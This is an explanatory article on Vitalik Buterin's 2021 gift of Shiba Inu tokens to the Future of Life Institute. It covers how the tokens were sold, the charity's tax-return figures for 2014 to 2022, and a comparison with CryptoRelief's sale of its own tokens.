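# Vitalik Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency donation and the Future of Life Institute's endowment

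## The Future of Life Institute before 2021, and the terms this story needs

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-Canadian programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu (SHIB). FLI is a US nonprofit that campaigns, does policy work and makes grants on large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence. FLI valued the tokens at $665.8 million, and had held about $2.4 million at the start of that year. The proceeds have since paid for fellowships, research grants and public campaigns, and much of the money has moved into other legal entities. In March 2026 Buterin distanced himself from the institute.

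### FLI from 2014 to 2020

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University; and Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind. The same five still held the board seats ten years later. On its home page, FLI lists artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as its areas of work.

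In its first years, FLI mostly did work that didn't need a large budget, such as bringing well-known people together and publishing statements they signed. A 2015 conference in Puerto Rico produced an open letter on AI safety that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed. A 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, produced a set of principles for AI development. FLI also released *Slaughterbots*, a short film against autonomous weapons, and in 2018 drafted a letter calling for laws against such weapons.

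Grantmaking did, and for that FLI had Musk. He gave $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the first round awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. On Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, FLI describes this as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. (FLI now refuses money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, Musk's among them.)

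The yearly totals in the table come from *Future Of Life Institute*, a page where the news organisation ProPublica reproduces figures from the charity's tax returns.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $201,329 | $22,410 | $178,919 |
| 2015 | $2,107,287 | $1,704,686 | $581,519 |
| 2016 | $3,291,262 | $2,713,185 | $1,159,596 |
| 2017 | $2,305,931 | $1,952,106 | $1,513,421 |
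| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | $1,241,906 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $2,346,541 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $2,360,211 |

FLI's revenue was well below $10 million in every year in the table. Musk's gift may have reached FLI in instalments, since revenue for 2015 to 2018 adds up to $10.4 million. The totals are also consistent with part of the gift having gone to the researchers through another organisation.

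FLI's other support was modest. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave FLI general-support grants of $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020. The 2020 grant equaled more than a third of FLI's revenue that year. According to a profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Open Philanthropy has given FLI $1.9 million in total, and FLI received 1,500 donations from all sources between its founding and December 2022. Tallinn has also given money while sitting on FLI's board.

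By 2020, FLI's revenue had fallen by four fifths in a year and its spending had dropped to $468,809. It reported no salaries, for executives or anyone else, in 2020 or any earlier year, though it may have paid people as contractors, which a charity reports on other lines of its tax return. Its savings would have covered about five more years at the 2020 rate of spending. Buterin's $665.8 million donation equaled about 1,400 years of spending at that rate, and about 49 times everything FLI had taken in since 2014.

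### Buterin, Ethereum and the price of a token

Buterin was born in Russia in 1994, moved to Canada at six and co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* in 2011. In 2013 he wrote the paper that proposed Ethereum, and the network went live in 2015. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger of transactions shared by many computers. Bitcoin is also a blockchain, but Ethereum was designed to run other people's programs, including programs that issue new currencies. Anyone can create a token on Ethereum and send it to anyone else's address, which is how Buterin came to hold SHIB. He had already given to related causes in ether, Ethereum's own currency. He donated about $764,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, in 2017 and $2.4 million to a foundation for research on ageing in 2018.

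SHIB is a *meme coin*, a cryptocurrency whose price depends on popularity and jokes rather than on any use or income. Ether has a use, since people need it to pay for transactions on Ethereum. A SHIB buyer gets no share of a company's profits and no claim on any asset, and makes money only if a later buyer pays more.

A large holding of such a coin is hard to value. The usual method is to multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, which gives the *paper value*. For example, Buterin also sent 50 trillion SHIB and 500 ether to a Covid relief fund in India that month, and Fortune (2021) valued the gift at more than $1 billion. Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, told the magazine that the real dollar amount was probably much lower, because the market for SHIB was too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens. He advised the fund to sell slowly.

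What Marszalek meant by thin can be put in numbers. *Market depth* is the amount of an asset that a holder can sell before the price falls by a given percentage. Suppose that a token last traded at $1.00 and that these are all the offers to buy it:

- 100 tokens at $1.00
- 200 tokens at $0.80
- 300 tokens at $0.40
- 400 tokens at $0.20

Somebody's 1,000 tokens are worth $1,000 on paper. If they sell everything at once, they work down the list and collect $100, $160, $120 and $80, for a total of $460. The depth of this market, for a fall of 20 percent, is 300 tokens. Selling slowly gives new buyers time to arrive, so a patient holder may get well over $460, but with a meme coin there is a serious risk that interest dies before the last token is sold.

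### Reading a charity's accounts

Most of what people outside FLI can check about the money comes from *Form 990*, the yearly public return in which a US charity reports its income, spending, assets, pay and grants. A charity with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter version. FLI's first-year revenue was $201,329, slightly too high to qualify.

On this form, a charity reports donated tokens as a contribution, at their value when it received them. If it then sells them for less, it reports the loss on a separate line. FLI's return for 2021 shows contributions of $670.5 million and a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets, so the contributions figure alone overstates how much FLI had to spend. Each return also covers only one organisation. When charity A makes a grant to charity B, A's return lists B and the amount, but anyone who wants to know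 what happened to the money next has to find B's return.

FLI says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an *endowment*, meaning money that an organisation invests to fund its work over many years. A charity that spends 4 percent of a $100 million endowment each year has $4 million for its work, and if the investments earn more than 4 percent after inflation, the fund can last indefinitely. The word covers two quite different legal situations.

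In one kind of endowment, the donor sets the terms. For example, a donor might give a university $1 million on condition that it keeps the sum forever and spends only the returns, on scholarships. The trustees cannot use the $1 million to repair a roof unless the donor or a court releases them from the condition. In the other kind, the $1 million comes with no conditions, and the trustees themselves decide to invest it for the long run. They can later change their minds and spend it on the roof. Accountants call this second kind a board-designated endowment, a quasi-endowment, or "funds functioning as endowment".

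FLI's money looks like the second kind. FLI calls Buterin's contribution unconditional. It wrote in an earlier version of Future of Life Institute's *Finances* that it had covered the gap between income and spending in 2024 "out of our endowment", but for 2025 it used the more exact phrase "funds functioning as an endowment". The audited accounts for 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, support the later wording. They separate net assets with donor restrictions, which include permanent endowments, from those without, which management and the board may spend on any of the charity's main purposes. FLI listed all its net assets at the end of 2025 as being without donor restrictions, as it had for 2022 and 2023 in Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*. So the independence and stability that FLI credits to the endowment depend on the restraint of its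 directors, who could lawfully have spent the money much faster.

These accounts give an incomplete picture because other bodies hold the invested money. FLI's own net assets at the end of 2025 were only $4.3 million, far too little to be the endowment. How much an outsider can learn about the invested money depends on the kind of body that holds it.

A *donor-advised fund* is an account at a sponsoring charity. Suppose a woman puts $1 million into one. She takes her tax deduction immediately, then recommends grants to a food bank, a museum and other charities over the next ten years. The sponsor legally owns the money and may refuse a recommendation, though it seldom does. The money is very hard to trace because the sponsor's Form 990 lists the grants from thousands of accounts together, without matching any grant to its account.

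A *supporting organisation* is easier to follow, because it files its own return. US tax law treats a charity as a private foundation, with tighter rules and an excise tax on its investment income, unless the charity can show that it is a public charity. Many qualify by raising money from a broad public. A supporting organisation qualifies by serving another named charity. For example, a hospital might set up a separate foundation solely to hold and invest money for the hospital. That foundation may have one rich donor and still avoid the private-foundation rules. FLI's 2025 accounts cite the provision for supporting organisations, section 509(a)(3) of the tax code, for FLI itself. Readers can confirm this in Schedule A of Form 990, where a charity states its basis for claiming public charity status.

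*Related organisation* is a broader label, which on Form 990 means an organisation under common control with the filer. Two charities with different names, addresses and purposes are related if three of the five directors of one also form a majority of the other's board, but not if they share only one director.

A contribution in the Future of Life Institute's accounts can be money that Buterin gave in 2021, returning to FLI from a related organisation. FLI's largest transaction of 2025 is an example. FLI reported contributions of $45,234,659 for the year, and in a note to the accounts it reported that $45,197,838 of this came from the Lightcone Foundation, which it classes as a related party and whose board includes FLI's executive director. (The foundation is a grantmaker in Nevada and has no connection with Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the website LessWrong.) All other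 donors gave a total of $36,821. Germany's lobby register, in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), records the Lightcone payment as an unrestricted donation. That is correct but incomplete, because FLI explains on its website that it did little fundraising that year and drew on its endowment. Adding up FLI's contributions over the years would therefore count part of Buterin's gift twice.

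### Three figures for one gift

Published accounts of the gift give its size as $665.8 million, about $540 million or about $500 million. The highest figure is FLI's valuation of the tokens it received. Subtracting the $123.6 million loss on sales that FLI reported for 2021 gives $542 million, close to the $537.1 million in net assets it held at the end of that year. The lowest figure is a round estimate of the cash FLI received from selling the tokens. Comparing FLI's later spending with $665.8 million is misleading because FLI still had to sell the tokens and never had that much cash.

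## May 2021: how Buterin came to hold the tokens and gave them away

### Half the supply, unasked

In August 2020 an anonymous developer using the name Ryoshi created SHIB and sent Buterin about half of all the tokens, which he hadn't asked for. His share was around 500 trillion tokens, according to the cryptocurrency news site Cryptonewz.

Ryoshi gave a reason in a "woofpaper", a joke version of the white paper that developers usually publish when they launch a cryptocurrency. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, a Fortune article on the Indian gift by McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), quotes Ryoshi as writing that there is "no greatness without vulnerability", and that SHIB would grow and survive as long as Buterin didn't "rug" its holders. A rug pull is an insider sale big enough to wreck the price. In effect, Ryoshi was betting that a rich and famous programmer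 wouldn't bother to sell a joke coin. If Ryoshi was right, half the supply would stay off the market and everyone else's tokens would be scarcer.

Buterin gave a blunter explanation on 13 March 2026, in a post on X that also criticised FLI's later turn to political campaigning. He wrote that SHIB's creators wanted to put "Vitalik owns half our supply" in their marketing and become the next Dogecoin, the best-known of the dog-themed coins, according to Malwa (2026), *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*. The people behind two other meme coins, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, also sent him roughly half their supply, according to Stockhead's *Buterin recounts ‘insanely crazy’ Shiba Inu story*, a June 2021 report on his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

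Estimates of what the tokens were worth on paper by early May 2021 differ widely. Malwa gives a value of over $1 billion, while *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion*, a history posted to a forum for effective altruists, gives about $13 billion at the peak for all his meme coins together. The higher figure is more consistent with the token's price. The Indian gift of 50 trillion SHIB had an estimated value of $1.2 billion on 12 May, or $24 per million tokens, and at that price 500 trillion would come to $12 billion, though nobody could have sold them for close to that amount.

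### Two numbers on paper

The creators had sent their tokens to one of Buterin's *cold wallets*, an Ethereum address whose private key the owner keeps off any computer connected to the internet. The key is a number up to 78 digits long, and anyone who knows it can spend everything at that address. Buterin had split his key into two numbers, written on separate pieces of paper, and he had to add them together before he could sell or give away the tokens.

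Splitting a key this way protects it well. For example, suppose keys have only two digits and the key is 58. The owner picks a random number, say 83, and writes it on the first piece of paper. On the second he writes 75, because 83 plus 75 is 158, which becomes 58 once he drops the hundred. A burglar who finds only the 75 learns nothing about the key, because the other number could be anything from 0 to 99 and every key is still possible.

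Coronavirus restrictions had stranded Buterin in Singapore, and a paper he needed was in Canada. By his 2026 account, he phoned his stepmother, had her read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, and added it to another number he had copied from a paper in his backpack. In the Fridman interview, he had said that both papers were at the family home. He also bought a new laptop for the job.

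The same wallet held 325,000 ether, worth about A$1.2 billion when Stockhead wrote its report. Once he had opened the wallet, Buterin thought it safest to move the ether too, so he sent it all to a multi-signature wallet, which pays out only when several people approve. He told Fridman that he spent a few stressful days checking the new wallet and audited some of its code himself, because he feared that a bug or a mistake would lose him all his ether. During the same period, he was deciding what to do with billions of dollars in meme coins.

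Meanwhile, some effective altruists, whose movement looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money, had noticed Buterin's holdings. Between 7 and 10 May, Greg Colbourn proposed in a Facebook group that someone contact Buterin and suggest he cash out around a billion dollars for the movement's causes. Luke Cockerham warned against making the suggestion in a public tweet, which would alert traders to a possible huge sale. Another member wrote to Buterin's father. Buterin began giving the money away on 12 May. Colbourn later wrote that the group might have had some influence, but he wasn't sure it could claim credit.

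Buterin probably didn't need a Facebook group to point out that the money could do good, though the messages may have affected the timing. He had given to one of effective altruism's favoured charities in 2017. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said that he "fully identified" as an effective altruist when he got the tokens. He also told Fridman that he had seen more and more people talking about the coins and realised how much good the money could do.

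### The gifts

Buterin first sold what tokens he could for ether, then donated ether and later SHIB itself. The table values ether at $3,600, the price implied by Fortune's figure of $1.8 million for 500 ether.

| Recipient | Purpose | What Buterin sent | Paper value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoRelief | Covid relief in India | 50 trillion SHIB and 500 ether | about $1.2 billion | McGregor and colleagues |
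| FLI | Large-scale technological risks | SHIB, roughly 40 trillion (estimated below) | $665.8 million | FLI's valuation |
| Methuselah Foundation | Longer healthy lives | 1,000 ether, plus meme coins | about $330 million, of which $3.6 million in ether | Stockhead for the ether; estimate from May 2021 for the total |
| GiveWell | Finding and funding effective charities, mostly in global health | 13,292 ether | $48 million | Stockhead |
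| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | AI safety research | 1,050 ether | $3.8 million | *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* |
| Charter Cities Institute | New cities with their own rules | 500 ether | $1.8 million | *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* |

Buterin's gifts in ether totaled 16,342, worth about $59 million, which is close to what he seems to have raised by selling tokens. Stockhead, an Australian site, put the sale at $80 million, which would be about US$62 million if it was using Australian dollars, as its other figures for the gifts suggest. He had plenty of other ether and could have given more, but the similar amounts suggest that he donated the proceeds of his sales and then looked for another way to use the tokens he hadn't sold.

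### What the news did to the price

Buterin announced the Indian gift on Wednesday 12 May. By the next day SHIB had fallen 33 percent, cutting its total market value by nearly $4 billion to $7.6 billion. Akita Inu fell 44 percent and Dogelon Mars 57 percent. The gift caused only part of these declines, since the whole market was weak and ether also lost 10 percent in the same 24 hours. But SHIB fell more than three times as far as ether because traders had priced the coin as if half the supply would never move, and now some of it had moved to a charity that needed cash.

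Some holders attacked Buterin on Reddit and elsewhere, while others praised him. Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon who ran CryptoRelief, told SHIB holders not to worry and promised to act responsibly. The coin's promoters took the gift as an endorsement and wrote on SHIB's Twitter account that Buterin had given it "invaluable legitimacy". Buterin later told Fridman that for every holder who complained, ten were happy that their "fun pyramid gambling thing" had ended up helping the public.

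Later that month Buterin *burned* most of his remaining SHIB, sending the tokens to an address for which nobody has the key, so that no one can ever spend them again. Cryptonewz puts the amount at 410 trillion SHIB, worth about $6.7 billion at the time. That was about four fifths of the SHIB that Ryoshi had sent him. After the burn, he could no longer flood the market with half the supply, a risk the coin had carried since its launch.

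### How many tokens FLI received, and when

FLI's gift, the second-largest on paper, is missing from the lists of recipients that circulated at the time. Stockhead names GiveWell, the Methuselah Foundation and CryptoRelief, and says Buterin burned the rest. Ethereum developer Hudson Jameson's list on Twitter has GiveWell, MIRI, the Charter Cities Institute and CryptoRelief. Malwa's article gives no date or number of tokens for the FLI gift. Ethereum's public ledger records both, but finding them requires knowing which addresses to look up.

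Buterin received 500 trillion tokens, burned 410 trillion and gave 50 trillion to CryptoRelief, which leaves about 40 trillion. This is a rough estimate made without the ledger. He sold some tokens himself, which would lower the figure, and all three numbers are rounded, so the true count could easily be several trillion higher or lower.

FLI's valuation suggests that it received its tokens after the price had fallen, around the time of the burn. If 40 trillion tokens were worth $665.8 million, each million was worth about $16.60. That is close to the $16.30 per million implied by the burn, and below the $24 implied by the Indian gift on 12 May. A later transfer would also explain why FLI isn't on a list of the gifts of 12 and 13 May, but not why Stockhead's June report omits it.

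According to Malwa's summary of Buterin's 2026 post, Buterin sold what he could, gave $50 million to GiveWell, then split the remaining SHIB in half between CryptoRelief and FLI. The summary doesn't mention that he also burned more than 400 trillion tokens. Given that burn, the "remaining" SHIB can only mean the tokens he had decided to give away, and the two gifts, of 50 trillion and about 40 trillion, were roughly equal. Buterin has not hidden the burn. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he had given away a big portion of the tokens and burned the rest.

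### Why he gave tokens, and what he expected

If Buterin had sold all his SHIB for dollars before donating, he would have been selling into a thin market while people watched his address. He also thought he had very little time. He told 80,000 Hours that the coins could have dropped by 90 percent the next day, and that India was in an acute emergency where late help would do much less good. He could act at once by giving the tokens themselves and leaving the charities to sell them.

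Buterin had put $25,000 into Dogecoin, a meme coin, in 2014. When its price took off earlier in 2021, he told friends to "drop everything and scramble", and they sold half his coins at 7 cents each, for $4.3 million. The price then dropped to 4 cents, and he felt like an amazing trader, but by early May the price had reached 70 cents. He donated the profit from Dogecoin too.

In the Fridman interview, Buterin admitted some regret about SHIB. He said he could probably have gotten more for the tokens by talking to knowledgeable traders, but might also have missed the chance altogether if he had hesitated.

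Buterin wrote in his 2026 post that he had expected FLI to cash out $10 million to $25 million, because there were so few buyers for SHIB. That is between 1.5 and 4 percent of FLI's valuation of the gift. FLI actually raised roughly $500 million.

Buterin's surprise at how much the charities raised seems to have been real, even if his exact figures are from memory. Suspicion of his estimate is reasonable, since he published it while distancing himself from FLI, and a low expectation makes him look less responsible for what FLI did with the money. But in 2024, two years earlier, he had said almost the same thing about a different charity, telling 80,000 Hours that he had expected CryptoRelief to get at most about $25 million for its tokens. And in June 2021, only weeks after the gifts, he told Fridman how impressed he was by the amounts the charities had been able to raise.

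On paper, CryptoRelief and FLI received by far the most, and GiveWell's $48 million in ether was small by comparison. But if Buterin expected each SHIB gift to yield no more than $25 million, he thought GiveWell's was the largest, about as large as the other two combined. He probably thought the FLI gift was about the size of Musk's $10 million gift in 2015, or somewhat larger.

This matters for how closely he might have looked at FLI's plans. Buterin said FLI gave him a "comprehensive roadmap" covering all the major existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He listed biological, nuclear and AI risks. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes the passage, in which he adds that FLI planned "pro-peace and pro-epistemics" work. By epistemics he meant helping people find out what is true when others are trying to mislead them.

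The roadmap as Buterin describes it fits the areas of work that FLI lists on its home page, but he wrote that description five years later. The roadmap would have bound FLI only if he had made it a condition of the gift. FLI calls the gift unconditional, so it was free to change its plans. Buterin had also given FLI many times more money than he thought he was giving.

### CryptoRelief and Balvi

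CryptoRelief is a good comparison because it was also small and received the same kind of token from Buterin in the same month. Nailwal had announced it on 24 April 2021, during India's second wave of Covid, which was killing more than 4,000 people a day by the week of Buterin's gift. By 13 May it had given away $1.4 million worth of supplies, including oxygen cylinders and concentrators. Buterin's gift was worth more than 800 times that on paper.

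The organisers had to raise as much as possible without ruining SHIB holders. Ketan Surana, a director of the exchange Coinsbit India, told Fortune that they could sell the tokens through Indian or overseas exchanges, all at once or in parts, or use them to pay willing suppliers. A CryptoRelief spokesperson said professionals were working on it and the fund should get a large part of the $1.2 billion.

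According to Buterin, CryptoRelief eventually raised 470 million USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar. That is 39 percent of the $1.2 billion and about 19 times the most he had expected. This suggests that he had underestimated the market for SHIB, or the sellers' patience and skill, and that FLI's success with its own tokens was not just luck.

Spending the money took much longer. In August 2021 CryptoRelief agreed with UNICEF's India office to buy 160 million syringes, but the order ran into supply-chain problems. By mid-October, five months after the gift, CryptoRelief had paid out $36.28 million of the $429.59 million it had collected from all donors, or about 8 percent. Buterin had rushed because he thought India needed help within weeks, but most of the money was still unspent after the second wave passed.

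Some of this was unavoidable, because a group of volunteers that had just given away its first million dollars couldn't sensibly spend hundreds of millions in a few weeks, and it received cash only as it sold the tokens. Its plans also changed. In May 2021 the spokesperson had told Fortune that all the money would go to Covid relief. By 2024, Buterin said, CryptoRelief had spent over half of it, partly on the Covid response and partly on long-term improvements to India's biomedical infrastructure.

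Another part went to Balvi, Buterin's fund for open-source work against Covid and other airborne diseases. Cryptonewz reports that CryptoRelief returned some of the money to him because of uncertainty over Indian regulation, and that he then started Balvi. He thus regained a say over part of his donation, but never over FLI's share. Balvi has supported early detection of outbreaks, research on long Covid, home tests, more comfortable masks, and cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light. Since CryptoRelief itself had spent more than half of the 470 million USDC by 2024, Balvi's part must have been less than $235 million.

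## 2021 to 2022: turning the tokens into dollars

In spring 2021 FLI came to own roughly 40 trillion SHIB, a joke cryptocurrency. It had four employees at the end of that year, according to Intellispect, a website that reproduces charities' tax returns. To pay for research or staff, FLI first had to sell the SHIB for dollars, and it needed enough buyers that its own selling wouldn't crash the price.

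### Why a large sale brings in less than the paper value

When strangers sent Buterin tokens, he usually sold them on Uniswap, according to DL News' *Vitalik’s $1bn crypto maze*, an investigation of the Indian gift. Uniswap is an automated exchange. It doesn't match buyers with sellers. Instead, a program holds a pool of tokens and a pool of money, and trades with anyone who turns up. In the basic version, one rule sets the price: the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars must be the same after a trade as before it. (This ignores a small fee, and the money is usually ether or a digital dollar.)

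Suppose the pool contains x tokens and y dollars, and somebody sells it d tokens. The pool then has x + d tokens. To keep the product at xy, it must hold xy/(x + d) dollars, so the seller gets y − xy/(x + d) = y·d/(x + d) dollars.

The price before the sale was y/x, so the seller's tokens had a paper value of y·d/x. Dividing the proceeds by the paper value gives x/(x + d), so the share of it a seller collects depends only on the size of the sale relative to the pool. The price falls further, to its starting value times the square of that fraction. The table shows sales into a pool of 1,000 tokens and $1,000, where the price starts at $1.00.

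| Tokens sold | Paper value | Dollars received | Share of paper value | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | $9.90 | 99% | $0.98 |
| 100 | $100 | $90.91 | 91% | $0.83 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | 50% | $0.25 |
| 9,000 | $9,000 | $900 | 10% | $0.01 |

The pool can never pay out more than its $1,000, no matter how many tokens the seller has. Its market depth for a 20 percent price fall is 118 tokens, meaning that selling that many would lower the price by 20 percent and bring in about $106.

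In a June 2021 podcast that DL News quotes, Buterin said of his dog coins, "After you sell $1 million worth you're gonna crash it." By the rule above, taking $1 million out of a pool with about $9.5 million on the money side would cut the price by 20 percent. His warning was reasonable for a single pool of that size, but SHIB holders could also sell elsewhere.

### How a seller can do better

Splitting the sale into pieces does not by itself raise more money. Someone who sells 500 tokens into the example pool gets $333, and selling another 500 immediately afterwards brings in $167, for a total of $500, the same as selling all 1,000 at once. But if new buyers restore the pool to its original state between the two sales, the second sale also brings in $333, and the total is $667. A seller with a large holding therefore needs to reach more buyers or wait for them.

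A listing on a big exchange immediately brings in more buyers, because the exchange's customers can buy the token without learning to use something like Uniswap. These exchanges mostly run order books, which are lists of offers like the four in the earlier example of market depth. Traders who profit from price differences link the order books to the automated pools. If a large sale makes SHIB cheap in one market, they buy it there and sell it where it is still expensive, so the seller is in effect drawing on the money in all of these markets.

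A holder can also sell privately through a broker, who finds a buyer for a large block at an agreed price, often a little below the market price. The sale never appears in a public order book, so other traders are less likely to notice it and sell first.

Selling over months is the simplest method. For example, if people trade $500 million of a token every day and a holder sells 1 percent of that amount, or $5 million a day, it needs 100 days to raise $500 million at a steady price. Its sales would hardly affect the market, but if demand collapsed on day 50, it would still have half its tokens to sell.

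The formula also leaves out what traders do when they expect a big sale. After news of the Indian gift, small investors sold SHIB "in droves", according to Inc42's *Ethereum Founder Vitalik Buterin Donates $1 Bn Worth Of Meme Coin*, before CryptoRelief's volunteers had worked out how to sell anything. Analysts told Fortune they expected the price to swing for days while traders waited to see what the fund would do. FLI may have had an easier time because its gift made no headlines that would have prompted holders to sell first.

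### How CryptoRelief sold its tokens

CryptoRelief's sale is much better documented than FLI's. CryptoRelief received 50.7 trillion SHIB, worth $1.02 billion at the time according to DL News. Evgeny Gaevoy, the chief executive of the British *market maker* Wintermute, offered to sell the tokens at cost, partly to try out his company's trading algorithms. A market maker constantly offers both to buy and to sell an asset and earns the difference between the two prices. Gaevoy thought the sale could recover at most half of the tokens' paper value.

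Wintermute sold in several batches, on both automated and conventional exchanges. It handed over 463,898,925 USDC, about 45 percent of the paper value, or $9.15 per million tokens. Buterin's figure of 470 million is a slight overestimate. CryptoRelief then had to exchange the USDC for ordinary money, which it arranged through other firms. By early 2023 it had converted just under $100 million and sent another $100 million in USDC back to Buterin for his Balvi fund. It still held $274 million in cryptocurrency, nearly all of it USDC.

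Buterin had probably made the market bigger, partly by burning most of his SHIB. The Swedish trader Eric Wall told DL News that the gift also gave SHIB a legitimacy it didn't deserve, and that people were putting money into it as if Buterin backed it the way Musk backed Dogecoin. If Wall is right, the gifts attracted some of the buyers who made the charities' sales possible. But one existing holder wrote to CryptoRelief's volunteers that SHIB investors were watching their life savings melt.

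### FLI's sale, and its tax return for 2021

No reliable published account gives the dates of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) sales, the exchanges it used or the firm that handled them. FLI's finances page describes the gift but not the sale. When CoinDesk (2026) asked about the donated amount, FLI did not immediately reply. Wintermute sold the same coin for another charity that year, but DL News doesn't mention FLI in its account of that sale, so naming Wintermute as the firm FLI used would be a guess.

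*Shiba Inu sees $464M unwind after Buterin gift*, an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, goes further and denies that FLI sold any tokens. It attributes the whole sale to CryptoRelief and cites DL News, which makes no such claim about FLI. It mixes up the two gifts, comparing CryptoRelief's $463.9 million in proceeds with the $665 million paper value of FLI's tokens. It also contradicts both Buterin and FLI's tax return. FLI may well have hired someone to sell the tokens, but it reported the loss as its own and finished the year with hundreds of millions of dollars in other assets.

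The table follows FLI's net assets through 2021, using the lines that Intellispect reproduces from the return. The totals match those of ProPublica.

| 2021 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | $2,360,211 |
| Non-cash gifts | +$665,882,523 |
| Other contributions | +$4,647,936 |
| Investment income | +$2,559,652 |
| Loss on sales of assets | −$123,558,439 |
| Expenses | −$16,065,773 |
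| Other changes, found by subtraction | +$1,237,357 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $537,063,467 |

Buterin's tokens made up all or nearly all of the non-cash gifts. Charities can remove donors' names from the public copies of their returns, so the evidence linking him to the gifts comes from other sources, including FLI's own statements. Most of the other $4.6 million came from Musk's foundation, which gave FLI $4 million that year, according to *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022). Everyone else gave about $650,000. The final adjustment of $1.2 million is probably a rise in the value of investments that FLI hadn't sold, which Form 990 leaves out of revenue.

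FLI's loss on sales is the best evidence of what the tokens brought in. On Form 990, this loss includes the cost of selling, so a charity that records a donated token at $100, sells it for $85 and pays a broker $4 reports a loss of $19. FLI's $123.6 million loss may therefore include payments to whoever sold the tokens on its behalf. FLI separately reported $78,046 in investment management fees, far too little to be a normal commission on a sale of this size.

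Subtracting the loss on sales from the gift's recorded value leaves $542.3 million, or 81 percent of that value. FLI raised this amount from the tokens only if it sold all of them in 2021 and the whole loss came from those sales. If some of the loss came from investments bought with the proceeds, the tokens brought in more than $542.3 million. If FLI still had tokens at the end of the year, the final total depends on what they sold for later.

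FLI's proceeds were 81 percent of paper value and CryptoRelief's were 45 percent, partly because the two paper values use different starting prices. CryptoRelief's uses the price before news of the gift sent SHIB down, while FLI seems to have received its tokens after the fall, at around $16.60 per million. At that price, CryptoRelief's tokens would have been worth about $840 million, and its proceeds would have been 55 percent of that.

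Even so, FLI seems to have done better per token. If it had 40 trillion tokens, it collected about $13.60 per million, compared with CryptoRelief's $9.15. It might have sold at a better time or more patiently, or it might have received more than 40 trillion tokens. If it received 50 trillion, it collected $10.85 per million, and most of its advantage disappears.

FLI almost certainly didn't sell everything at once. Under the constant-product rule, a seller who wanted to receive 81 percent of $665.8 million from a single sale would need a pool holding $2.9 billion in cash and $2.9 billion in SHIB. The total market value of SHIB on 13 May was only $7.6 billion. FLI must have had many buyers, probably in several places and over weeks or months. We can't infer from the 19 percent loss how much FLI's own selling moved the price, because even a careful seller could lose that much in a falling market.

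FLI's year-end assets give some idea of the timing. It had $78.0 million in cash and savings, $335.0 million in "other securities" and $123.9 million in "other assets", plus a small loan it had made. The 2021 form had no separate line for cryptocurrency, so a charity might have reported it under either "other securities" or "other assets". The $123.9 million could include unsold SHIB, as well as USDC that FLI had taken as payment and not yet exchanged for dollars. That figure is close to the $123.6 million loss, but this looks like a coincidence. Charities describe large holdings of these kinds in Schedule D of the return.

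Even if all the "other assets" were unsold SHIB, FLI would have raised about $418 million from the tokens by the end of December 2021, provided that the "other securities" weren't cryptocurrency too. FLI's accounts for 2022 listed digital assets separately, at only $28,400. FLI had therefore sold or given away nearly all its tokens within about 19 months of receiving them.

### What happened to the money in 2022

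During 2022 FLI's net assets fell by 98 percent, from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. FLI gave most of this money to other organisations, including related ones, but it also lost a great deal on its investments.

| 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | $537,063,467 |
| Donations | +$21,898 |
| Dividends and interest | +$4,357,514 |
| Losses on assets sold | −$90,006,069 |
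| Other investment losses | −$60,820,254 |
| Grants to charitable organisations | −$372,709,520 |
| Programmes | −$5,143,597 |
| Management and general costs | −$1,185,936 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $11,577,503 |

Grants accounted for 71 percent of the fall and investment losses for 29 percent. FLI's running costs equaled about 1 percent of the fall, and its income offset roughly two thirds of them.

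FLI reported revenue of negative $85.6 million on its tax return, which includes a $90.0 million loss on sales. That figure excludes a further $60.8 million loss on unsold investments, because Form 990 records a fall in their value as a separate change in net assets. FLI's own accounts combine the two into a single loss of $150.8 million.

FLI had only $11.4 million in investments left at the end of the year, so most of the $60.8 million loss was probably on assets it gave away. For example, if a charity owns shares worth $100 in January and donates them in September, when they are worth $70, its accounts will show a $30 loss and a $70 grant.

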